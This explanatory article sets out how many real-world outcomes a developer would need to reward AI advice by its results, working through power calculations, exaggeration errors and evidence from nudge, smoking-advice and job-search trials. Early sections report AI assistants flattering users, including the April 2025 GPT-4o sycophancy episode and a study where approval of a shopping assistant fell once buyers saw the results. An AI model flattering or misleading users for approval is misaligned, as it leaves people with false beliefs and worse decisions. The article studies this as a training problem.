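# How many outcomes are needed to reward AI advice by its results

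## What does it mean to reward advice by its outcome?

An outcome reward is a training signal that a developer computes from what later happened to the people an AI system advised. A rating, by contrast, records what somebody thought of the advice on reading it. If a model helps a person look for work, a rating can arrive within a minute of the reply, while an outcome reward has to wait until the person has found a job or failed to. The choice of reward could affect many people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask language models for personal advice. Outcome rewards are appealing, but they pose a statistical problem because people find work, or don't, for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with the advice.

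### From ratings to outcomes

A language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually train it. They take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers that people wrote. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer. The developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The standard assumption is that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, she is as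 likely to pick either answer, and if one is a point higher, she picks it about 73% of the time. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with.

All of this depends on what a rater thinks of an answer when she reads it. That mostly works for a question like the name of a president, because she can look it up. But the value of advice depends on what happens after somebody acts on it, and that hasn't happened yet when the conversation ends. The rater therefore has to predict the result, using information that came largely from the adviser.

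Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this forecast the foresight value of the advice, meaning the benefit a person expects given her beliefs after the conversation. Hindsight value does not depend on those beliefs. To see how much the two can differ, they trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings (a larger language model stood in for the raters) and recruited people online to choose products with its help. The participants could not see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. Straight after the conversation, they rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 2.65 once the buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Liang and colleagues propose showing raters simulated consequences before they rate.

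Ratings of real conversations fit the same pattern, with some complications. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They flagged conversations that risked leaving users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Users approved of the flagged conversations more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average where a transcript showed that the user had already acted on such a reply, for example by sending a message the model had drafted. This is partly because these cases were often identified by users' expressions of regret. I think the more telling result is that approval stayed above average where users had taken on false beliefs. Waiting longer to collect a rating makes it more accurate only if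 the user notices in the meantime that something went wrong.

This problem has occurred in released products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after training it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal was one of several changes that may have contributed. In a post at the time, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

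Long-term satisfaction is still an opinion, though a better-informed one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They propose "grounded rewards" instead, which are signals that come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Users' reports also count if they describe something the user has experienced, such as whether a cake was tasty.

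An employment adviser that is rewarded when people have jobs six months later would fit this proposal well, because flattery that leaves somebody unemployed would earn no reward. But unlike a job search, the shopping study had a hidden table of product features that determined whether the buyer got what she wanted, so an honest answer to an attentive shopper led almost automatically to a good result.

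### Two job seekers

Suppose an AI adviser has two ways of answering people who have lost their jobs. Advice A is to apply widely to advertised vacancies. Advice B is to contact former colleagues and employers before turning to advertisements. Six months later, 50% of the people who get advice A have a job, compared with 52% of those who get advice B. These percentages are hypothetical, and the example assumes that B is the better advice.

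Ana, from the group given advice A, finds work, and Ben, from the group given advice B, does not. A developer might use per-response rewards, where each response is rewarded according to the one outcome that followed it. The response Ana received would get a 1 and the response Ben received would get a 0, so training would push the policy towards advice A, the worse of the two.

Pairs like this one are common. If we draw one person at random from each group, the person with advice A has a job and the person with advice B doesn't in 24% of draws (0.50 × 0.48). The reverse happens in 26% (0.52 × 0.50). In the other half of draws, both have jobs or neither does, so the pair doesn't favor either advice. When only one of the two has a job, that person received the better advice, B, 52% of the time.

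Many things besides the advice could explain why Ana has a job and Ben doesn't, and a reward of 1 or 0 records none of them. Ana may live in a city where employers are hiring, or have a trade in short supply. She may have ten more years of experience, or fewer savings and so less freedom to turn down a poor offer. Ben may have fallen ill, or ignored the advice and followed his brother-in-law's instead. His old employer may have stopped hiring the week he called. He may also start a job the day after the six-month mark.

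To know how the advice affected Ana, we would have to know what would have happened to her, in the same town and the same months, if the adviser had given her advice B. This is her counterfactual. She might have found work anyway, perhaps sooner, or she might still be looking. Ben's counterfactual is his outcome under advice A. Each of them lives through only one of their two possible outcomes, so even a complete diary of Ana's search would only record what happened under advice A. We also can't use Ben's result as Ana's counterfactual, because he differs from her in all the ways just listed.

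It is easier to compare two responses by ratings than by outcomes. In a pairwise comparison, a developer shows one rater two responses to the same prompt and asks which she prefers. Comparing outcomes in the same way would require one person to go through the same six months of job-hunting twice, following different advice each time, which is impossible.

### Separating the advice from everything else

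A simple model makes the problem easier to handle. Score a job as 1 and no job as 0, and write each person's outcome as

y = q + e

where q is the contribution of the advice and e is everything else. Only differences in q matter for comparing advice, so its zero point is a matter of convenience. A handy choice is to set q at the mean outcome for each kind of advice, that is, the sum of the scores divided by the number of people. This gives q = 0.50 for advice A and q = 0.52 for advice B, and e then averages zero under either.

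For Ana, y is 1 and q is 0.50, so e is 0.50. For Ben, y is 0 and q is 0.52, so e is −0.52. Ana's outcome exceeds Ben's by 1, of which the advice accounts for −0.02 and everything else for 1.02. The variation in e is noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the advice did not cause. A developer sees y but not q or e.

The standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Under advice A, half the people score 1 and half score 0, so everybody is 0.5 away from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.5. Under advice B, it is almost the same. Dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation gives the standardised effect, d, which here is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. Researchers use d to put different outcomes on one scale, so that they can compare an effect on employment with an effect on exam marks or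 blood pressure.

Comparing large groups can partly make up for not knowing how each person would have done with the other advice, but only if the groups are alike to begin with. Suppose job seekers choose between the two kinds of advice themselves, and the more determined ones tend to choose B. People with advice B would then do better even if the advice made no difference. This error is called bias, and it pushes estimates in one direction. More outcomes from the same source would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. Averaging over more people does reduce noise, which pushes some estimates up and others down.

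Randomisation deals with this kind of bias by letting chance decide who gets which advice. The groups, called arms, will then be similar on average in determination, health, savings and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial with nine arms and 2,302 people in the UK. In eight arms, GPT-4o discussed the participant's health, career or relationships, under instructions that differed between arms. In the ninth, the control arm, it discussed hobbies. The researchers questioned participants again two to three weeks later. Bias can return at this stage if, for instance, people for whom things went badly are more likely to stop replying in one arm than in another. About 95% of participants replied, and the researchers found no evidence that drop-out differed between arms.

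Even a well-run trial can miss a real difference, because one arm may by chance get more of the lucky people. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly use a two-sided 5% test, in which they declare a difference only if a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time if the advice made no difference. They then choose the number of people per arm, n, that gives 80% power. For the job seekers, n must be large enough that four out of five such trials would detect the gap between 50% and 52%.

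### Three questions about whether advice works

The claim that advice worked can mean that a particular response helped a particular person, that this kind of response helps people on average, or that one model advises better than another. Testing these claims takes very different amounts of data.

Whether advice A helped Ana depends on what would have happened to her with the other kind of advice, and we can't learn that from other people's outcomes, however many we collect. The table shows two populations of 100 job seekers, sorted by what would happen to each person under each kind of advice.

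| What would happen | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds work with either advice | 50 | 40 |
| Finds work only with advice B | 2 | 12 |
| Finds work only with advice A | 0 | 10 |
| Finds work with neither | 48 | 38 |

In both populations, 50 people find work with advice A and 52 with advice B. A randomised trial would give the same two percentages for each population, however many people took part. Yet in Population 1 advice B harms nobody, and Ana would certainly have found work with it. In Population 2, 10 of the 50 people who find work with advice A would not find it with advice B, so there is a one in five chance that Ana is one of them. Breaking the results down by age or occupation might narrow the possibilities, but it would not show whether Ana would have found work with advice B.

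The reward for what the adviser told Ana is at best one data point for judging advice A, although it looks like a judgment on that particular response. A trial can show whether advice B beats advice A on average, because that depends only on the difference in q. The trial has to be large when the difference is small. Advice B might also suit engineers and fail waiters, and a developer who wants to know that needs enough engineers and enough waiters in both arms. A model that answers thousands of kinds of question would need outcomes for each kind, unless results from one comparison can be used in the next.

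Comparing two models avoids that multiplication, because every user of a model counts towards one average, whatever they asked. Companies already run such trials. OpenAI tests a promising model on a small number of users and looks at aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use; a test of advice would measure later outcomes instead. The difference between two models may be smaller than the difference between two kinds of advice, though, because each model gives a mix. If an old model gives advice B to 30% of job seekers and a new one gives it to 80%, their users' employment rates will be 50.6% and 51.6%, half the difference between the two kinds of advice. The comparison also produces only one average for each model, so a company can use it to choose which model to release, but not which of the model's responses to reward.

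## How many outcomes does it take to tell better advice from worse?

Suppose a developer tests the two kinds of advice on 100 job seekers each. The true employment rates are 50% and 52%, but the developer sees only these 200 people's outcomes, and the group given the worse advice, A, comes out ahead in more than a third of such trials. Larger groups make this less likely. The group size needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much outcomes vary, and a short formula relates the three.

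### Deriving the formula

Imagine repeating the trial many times with new people. The observed difference between the arms would change from one trial to the next, and the standard deviation of those differences is the standard error. If the outcome has standard deviation σ, the average of n people has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the difference between two arms of n people has variance 2σ²/n, and

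standard error = σ√(2/n)

For the job seekers, σ is 0.5, so with 100 people per arm the standard error is 7 percentage points, while the true difference is 2 points.

The detection threshold comes next. If the advice made no difference, the observed differences would form a bell curve around zero, and 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. A two-sided 5% test therefore declares a difference only when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. (The bell curve is an approximation. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* treats it as adequate from about 30 people per group, and trials of advice will be far larger.)

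Now suppose the advice does make a difference. The observed gaps then form a bell curve around the true difference. If the true difference sat exactly on the threshold, half of all trials would fall short and miss it. To bring the misses down to 20%, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Writing the true difference as d × σ and solving for n gives

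n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

for each arm. The last column of the table translates d into a gap in employment when about half of people find work.

| Standardised effect (d) | People per arm | Approximate gap in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 25 points |
| 0.2 | 390 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2.5 points |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1 point |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 0.5 points |

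Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. This makes the assumed effect the most important number in the calculation. A developer who plans for d = 0.1 when the true effect is 0.05 will recruit only a quarter of the people the trial needs.

Studies are often too small to detect small effects. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies on the training of doctors, nurses and other health workers. The median study had 25 participants, and fewer than 1% of studies had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The paper also reports that teaching people something usually beats teaching them nothing by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, while one way of teaching usually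 beats another by only 0.1 to 0.3. A trial of advice A against advice B is like the second comparison, since everybody in it gets advice.

### Yes/no outcomes and rare harms

When the outcome is yes or no, the standard deviation follows from the rate itself. A group in which a share p has a job has a variance of p(1 − p), which gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800 per arm. The developer has to advise 19,600 people, wait six months and find out what happened to all of them. Roughly 5,000 people in each arm will then have jobs, with 196 more on average in the arm that received advice B.

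Improvements in rarer outcomes are harder to detect. Suppose 2% of people suffer some failure after following the usual advice, such as losing a new job within a month, and better advice cuts this to 1.8%. Detecting that improvement takes about 73,000 people per arm, even though cutting failures by a tenth is a larger relative change than raising employment from 50% to 52%. The difference in percentage points is ten times smaller than in the employment example, while the standard deviation falls only from 0.5 to 0.14.

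For very rare harms, a developer may just want to show that the rate is below some limit. Suppose 1 in 10,000 job seekers who follow advice A answers a fake advertisement and loses their savings. The chance of finding no case among 30,000 people is then 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. So if 30,000 outcomes contain no case, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This is the rule of three, which says that when n outcomes contain no event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If none of 300 test users is harmed, the developer can rule out only rates above 1%.

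Thirty thousand outcomes is the minimum, and it is enough only if none of them is a case. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, which is well within the limit, the chance of seeing no case in 30,000 outcomes is still only 22%. With one case, the developer needs about 47,000 outcomes to support the same claim. Somebody also has to check every outcome, because people who have lost their savings may be the least likely to answer a follow-up survey.

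The rule of three also puts an upper bound only on the total rate of the harm, including cases unrelated to the advice. People who never spoke to an AI adviser also answer fake advertisements. To find out whether advice A doubles the risk, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the developer has to compare arms again, with about 235,000 people in each.

### What raises the count

The figure of 9,800 depends on three assumptions, each unlikely in practice: that everybody in an arm follows the advice, that each person contributes one outcome, and that the developer makes a single comparison.

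More outcomes are needed when some people ignore the advice. If only people who follow advice B get the 2-point gain, and three-quarters of those given it do so, employment in that arm rises by 1.5 points. The required sample size varies with the inverse square of the effect, so this multiplies it by (1/0.75)², or about 1.8, to 17,400 per arm. Leaving out the people who didn't follow the advice would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, since those who did are probably more determined than the rest.

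Several outcomes from one person are worth less than the same number from different people. Suppose an assistant helps each user with 20 job applications, and the outcome is whether each one leads to an interview. A user with a sought-after trade will get many interviews and a user without one will get few, whatever the assistant tells them. For a trial in which each user stays in one arm, Naqvi and colleagues give the factor by which this inflates the variance:

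1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of outcomes per user and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes of the same user. With 20 outcomes per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so 20 applications by one user carry about as much information as one application from each of three users. More applications per user would add little, since even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. A comparison that needs 9,800 independent outcomes per arm would need about 65,700 outcomes per arm at 20 per user, from about 3,300 users.

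Ignoring the correlation is worse than having too little data, because the developer won't notice anything wrong. If it treats 9,800 applications from 490 users as independent, the true standard error is 2.6 times the one it calculates. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will then give one about 45% of the time.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of outcomes needed. Suppose the developer tests 20 separate pairs of answers at the 5% level, and in every pair the two answers are equally good. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has to meet a 0.25% standard. This works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.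 The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02, and n in the running example rises to about 18,700 per arm.

With 1,000 pairs, the threshold is 4.06 standard errors and n is about 30,000, so the stricter threshold only triples n. The total number of outcomes grows mostly because every pair needs new ones. A thousand comparisons, each with two arms of 30,000 people, take 60 million outcomes.

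These penalties multiply. If a quarter of people ignore the advice and the developer runs 20 comparisons, each comparison needs about 33,000 people per arm. The developer can reduce this number, for example by using what it knows about people beforehand to predict part of their outcomes.

### What too few outcomes produce

A significant result from a small trial can mislead, so a developer can't assume that running one is better than having no evidence. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) consider only trials that reach significance. They calculate how often the estimated effect is in the wrong direction (a Type S, or sign, error) and by what factor it is overstated on average (the exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M, or magnitude, error).

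Statistical power and the share of significant results that favour the worse advice both depend on the true difference divided by the standard error. The true difference is 2 points, and with 200 job seekers per arm the standard error is 5 points, so the ratio is 0.4. The observed gap is significant if it exceeds 9.8 points (1.96 × 5). It does so in favour of advice B, the better advice, in 5.9% of trials and in favour of advice A in 0.9%, so the power is about 7%. About 13% of the significant results (0.9 out of 6.8) favour the worse advice.

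Significant results exaggerate the true difference because no gap smaller than 9.8 points can reach significance. Each is nearly five times the true difference or more, and the average is about six times, or 12 points. A developer who set rewards by the size of these estimates would give one kind of advice about six times the credit it should get, and about one time in eight it would be the wrong kind. Picking the best-looking result from many such trials would exaggerate the difference further.

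Gelman and Carlin's formulas give the following for the running example.

| People per arm | Smallest significant gap | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 7% | 13% | 5.9 times |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 15% | 1.5% | 2.8 times |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 9,800 | 1.4 points | 80% | under 0.01% | 1.1 times |

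As trials grow, estimates with the wrong sign quickly disappear, but exaggerated estimates persist much longer. Even with 5,000 people per arm, a developer who sees a significant result should expect the real benefit to be smaller than the measured benefit.

Gelman and Carlin developed these measures in response to a survey of 2,972 people. The first child was a girl for 56% of the most attractive parents and 48% of everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Other research on sex ratios suggests any true difference is well under 1 percentage point. If it is 0.1 points, a significant result from a survey of this size has a 46% chance of pointing the wrong way and overstates the difference by a factor of 77 on average. Gelman and Carlin say it would take more than 500,000 parents per group to reduce the standard error to half that difference. This looks like a slip, since the formula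 they print gives 2 million per group.

The measures have critics, including Gelman. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), he wrote that he recommends these tools to others but wouldn't typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise results by whether they are significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised, because the original paper had firmly recommended the calculations, and quotes Gelman as saying that their value is fundamentally "rhetorical". *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* goes further and argues that the two measures don't help anyone design a study. It proposes testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about, instead of whether it differs from zero.

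For advice, that alternative requires more people. Suppose a 1-point gain is the smallest that would justify changing the model. The developer then has to distinguish a true gain of 2 points from a gain of 1, which takes about 39,000 people per arm at the same threshold and power.

The critics object to using significance as a filter, though they don't dispute the arithmetic in the table. The filter does cause the exaggeration. If a developer used the result of every trial, significant or not, the estimates would average out at the true 2 points. Any single trial with 200 people per arm would still be a poor guide, since advice A would look better about 34% of the time.

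### Does a developer have to wait for significance?

Being right 66% of the time is still better than tossing a coin. The developer has to tell the next job seeker something, and if it refuses to switch without a significant result, it has in effect chosen advice A. So perhaps a developer with a product in use shouldn't borrow its standard from scientists, who can leave a question open.

Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, work out this objection for medical trials. They compare the usual significance test with a simpler rule, choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial by any margin. They judge each rule by its regret, which is the difference between the treatments multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse one. With 200 job seekers per arm and a 2-point difference in employment, the simple rule picks advice A, the worse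 advice, about 34% of the time, so its regret is 0.34 × 2, or about 0.7 points. A developer that keeps advice A until B is significantly better will keep it in 94% of trials, for a regret of 1.9 points. Choosing by coin toss would have a lower regret, 1 point.

Manski and Tetenov calculate that keeping regret within 1 percentage point, whatever the true rates are, takes 145 people per arm with the simple rule and 3,488 with a one-sided 5% test. A conventional trial with 80% power to detect a 1-point difference needs 30,912 with the same one-sided test, or about 39,200 with the two-sided test.

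But a regret of 1 point is large when advice B is only 2 points better than advice A. With 145 people per arm, the simple rule would choose the worse advice 37% of the time. Regret falls with the square root of n, so keeping it within 0.2 points takes 25 times as many people, or about 3,600 per arm. The simple rule picks advice B in 80% of trials with about 880 people per arm, and in 95% with about 3,400. A developer that only wants to make the better choice most of the time therefore needs only between a tenth and a third of the conventional 9,800. That still means following hundreds or thousands of people for six months to compare two pieces of advice.

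The looser standard also limits what the developer may claim afterwards. A developer using the simple rule always picks a winner, even when the two kinds of advice are identical. This does no harm if the developer is only choosing what to tell job seekers, but it can if somebody treats the result as evidence that one kind is better, for example by rewarding the same style of advice in conversations about debt or divorce.

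How much this matters depends on whether the two mistakes are equally bad. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who suggested treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect by default in behavioural research. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, sees no reason for a doctor to accept that ratio. He also objects that a test doesn't account for how much patients lose from each kind of mistake.

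Manski and Tetenov examined a melanoma trial of 1,939 patients that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with monitoring them. The investigators had planned for a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which amounts to accepting a regret of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov counted lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, as a loss of one-fifth of a patient's welfare, and found that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within 0.85 points.

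For the job seekers, I think Manski is mostly right. Neither kind of advice has a special claim to be the default, and no patient has to undergo surgery if the developer switches. The exception is rare harm. If millions of people have already received advice A without disaster, the developer has some evidence of its safety that it lacks for advice B. A trial with 880 people per arm can't provide equivalent evidence for B. If none of the 880 people who receive B suffers a particular harm, the developer can conclude only that the harm affects fewer than about 1 in 290. A developer that accepts a smaller trial for comparing benefits will also learn less about harms.

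Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a third option for the developer, which is to collect more data before deciding. In their analysis, the right threshold depends on what more data would cost, measured in the same units as the benefit. The cheaper another trial is, the stronger the evidence a developer should require before it stops. If the second trial would be as precise as the first, the familiar threshold of 1.96 is right only when that trial costs 0.15% of the standard error.

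That is a very low cost per person. After a trial with 9,800 people per arm, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and 0.15% of that is roughly one job for every 100,000 people the developer will go on to advise. For a local employment office, a second trial would cost far more than that per person, so 1.96 is too strict. A developer that expects its AI adviser to help ten million job seekers can spread the cost over all of them, so 1.96 is too lenient if a second trial costs less than the value of about 107 jobs. The objection to the 5% test can therefore lead to either a stricter or a looser standard.

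Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out what people lose while they wait, which they consider reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. This is less reasonable with six-month outcomes, because a developer may replace its model before the second trial ends. If advice B is better and a million people get advice A during those six months, 20,000 fewer of them will find jobs than would have with advice B.

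## How large are the effects of advice in social-policy and medical trials?

A developer has to assume an effect size to decide how many people to follow. Earlier trials can suggest one, but published effects tend to be too large because researchers and journals favour significant results. Most trials also compare advice with no advice, or with the help people were already getting. A developer who rewards outcomes has the harder task of distinguishing between two answers that may both be sensible.

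### Nudges in journals and in government

The best evidence on exaggerated effects comes from nudges, which are small changes in how people receive information or choices, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. Like advice, a nudge costs little and leaves the decision to the person. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared two collections of randomised trials. One has 26 trials from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people. The other has 126 trials with 23 million people, run by two teams that apply behavioural science to US public services. These teams kept a record of every trial they ran, so the data include the failures. All the outcomes were yes or no, such as whether a member of the armed forces rejoined a savings plan.

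In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points (standard error 2.5), from a baseline of 26.0%. In the government trials, the average gain was 1.4 points (standard error 0.3), from a baseline of 17.2%. By the formula for yes/no outcomes, a developer will recruit about 430 people per arm if it plans on the journal figure and about 11,800 if it plans on the government figure.

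If the developer recruits 430 people per arm and the true effect is 1.4 points, its trial will have about 8% power, and any significant estimate in the right direction will be more than three and a half times the true effect. If the developer publishes only such an estimate, the next team to search the literature will find another large estimate and plan another small trial.

Something like this seems to have happened in the journals, where the median arm had 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos calculated the smallest effect that each trial could detect with 80% power. In the journal trials, the reported effect was about one point larger for each one-point increase in this minimum, so the trials with the least power had the largest reported gains. In the government trials, this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Journal trials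 with high power found effects of around 1 point, similar to those in the government trials.

The journal results also cluster just above the significance threshold. Taking the most significant nudge in each paper, DellaVigna and Linos counted nine papers that cleared the threshold of 1.96 standard errors by less than one standard error, and only two that missed it by less than one. They estimated that a trial with no significant result has about a 10% chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this lowered the journal average from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9.

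The 2020 working paper concluded that selective publication could account for all of the gap. The published version, DellaVigna and Linos (2022), puts the share at about 70% and attributes most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, researchers writing for journals more often approached people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. An AI adviser doesn't clearly belong with either group, since it can talk with people at length but never meets them.

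The estimate of 1.4 points may be too low. DellaVigna and Linos call it a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can achieve, partly because an agency can test several nudges and keep the best. But the best nudge's measured effect will be exaggerated, so a developer shouldn't use that figure to plan its next trial. DellaVigna and Linos also left out changes to default options (what happens if a person does nothing), which tend to have larger effects.

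Expert judgement only partly solves the problem. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4 points, which would lead a developer to recruit about 1,500 people per arm, an eighth of the number needed. People who worked on nudges professionally did much better, with a median forecast of 1.95 points, but a developer using that forecast would still recruit only about 6,100 people per arm, roughly half the number needed.

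### Trials of advice

Trials of doctors' advice to stop smoking are numerous enough to estimate its effect fairly precisely. Cochrane's *Does advice from doctors encourage people who smoke to quit* combines 42 trials with more than 31,000 smokers. It is cited as 2022, but its last search for trials was in early 2013. The main outcome was whether a person was not smoking at least six months after the advice. The review used chemically confirmed results where available and counted anyone lost to follow-up as a smoker.

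In 17 trials, smokers who received brief advice were 1.66 times as likely to quit as those who received no advice or usual care (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.94). The absolute effect is small because only 2 to 3% of smokers quit unaided. Advice would raise a quit rate of 2.5% to about 4.2%, so roughly one more patient in 60 would quit. A repeat trial would need about 1,850 people per arm to detect this increase, with a range of 1,000 to 4,200 across the confidence interval. Detecting an effect on survival would be much harder. Only one of the studies measured survival, and that study found no significant difference in death rates after 20 years.

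Among trials with job seekers, the closest match to the advice that Ana and Ben received is *Learning about Job Search* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2015), which posted a brochure to people in Germany who had recently lost their jobs. The brochure described the state of the labour market, encouraged people to keep searching, and recommended several ways of finding work, including through personal contacts. The researchers counted the days each person worked over the following year from social security records, which did not depend on people answering surveys.

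The 13,471 people in the brochure group worked an average of 1.2 days more than the 40,282 people in the control group. The standard error was also 1.2 days, and the confidence interval runs from 1.2 fewer days to 3.7 more. Some people worked all year and others not at all, and the standard error and group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 125 days, which makes d about 0.01. A repeat trial would need about 158,000 people per arm to have 80% power to detect that effect. If the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval, the trial would still need about 18,000 per arm.

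A small effect can be worth having. The brochure cost less than €1 per person, and Altmann and colleagues estimated that it raised earnings by about €150 over the year, which would make it better value than most public programmes. But the estimate isn't statistically significant, so even a trial with nearly 54,000 people was too small to establish whether the brochure was worth sending.

The brochure's effect may also differ between groups. For the half of the sample with the longest predicted unemployment (the at-risk half), the brochure added an estimated 4.7 days of work, with a standard error of 1.75. For the other half, the estimate was 1.9 fewer days, with a standard error of 1.9. The two estimates differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Altmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect larger effects among people at risk of long unemployment,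 and the result held after a correction for how they had defined the group. Still, when a trial finds a significant effect in a subgroup but not overall, the subgroup effect often shrinks in a repeat trial. Taken at face value, the estimate for the at-risk half gives a d of about 0.04 and requires about 10,900 people per arm, all from that half.

The brochure's effect may also understate the effect an AI adviser could have. Altmann and colleagues counted everyone they wrote to, including people who never opened the letter, while someone who asks an AI adviser a question will probably read the answer. The adviser can also tailor its answer to the person's occupation and experience.

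*Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2019) tested this more personal kind of advice. About 300 job seekers in Edinburgh came to a computer room every week for 12 weeks to search real vacancies. After three weeks, half gained access to a website that suggested related occupations, based on required skills and other workers' moves between occupations. Interviews increased by 44% relative to the control group, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Interviews doubled among people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations.

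The results for jobs went the other way. By the end, 22% of the people with the new website had found work, compared with 28% of those without it. This is weak evidence that the suggestions did harm, because the standard error of the difference is about 5 points and the outcome was unclear for another 15% of participants. If we ignore those missing outcomes, the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point loss to a 4-point gain. A trial of this size has 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more, which is far more than we should expect from a list of occupations.

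Belot and colleagues didn't design their study to measure effects on employment. They calculated that detecting a 44% increase in interviews would take 70 observations per arm, while detecting a similar proportional increase in job finding would take about 3,794. (Each person in their study contributed up to eight observations.) Jobs were rarer than interviews, and job seekers may also be less likely to turn interviews in unfamiliar occupations into jobs. The same advice can therefore look promising or useless depending on which outcome the developer rewards.

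Advice that works in small trials may not work at a larger scale. US college students must complete a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid, to get federal financial aid, and many eligible students never do. Several local campaigns had increased enrolment by sending reminders and information. *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2019) reports two trials of similar messages, one with a national application portal and one with a state agency. Together the trials reached more than 800,000 students, while the median earlier study had about 6,200. The messages had no detectable effect on how many students received aid or enrolled in college.

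The trials were large enough to detect small effects. One state comparison covered students already at college, with about 150,000 in the group that received messages and 367,000 in the control group. If the students' outcomes were independent, a comparison of this size could detect a difference of less than half a percentage point. Bird and colleagues suggest that students may pay more attention to a school or charity they know, that the large campaigns used more generic messages, or that students had become better informed, but they can't distinguish between these explanations. In the national trial, mobile carriers' spam filters blocked about 28% of the text messages, which would have diluted any effect.

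Education trials offer a broader benchmark, although they usually test teaching programmes rather than advice. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by two funders in the UK and the US. The average effect on achievement was 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a randomly chosen pupil from the programme group scores higher than a randomly chosen pupil from the control group 51.7% of the time. In the running example, when only one of two job seekers finds work, it is the one who received the better advice about as often.

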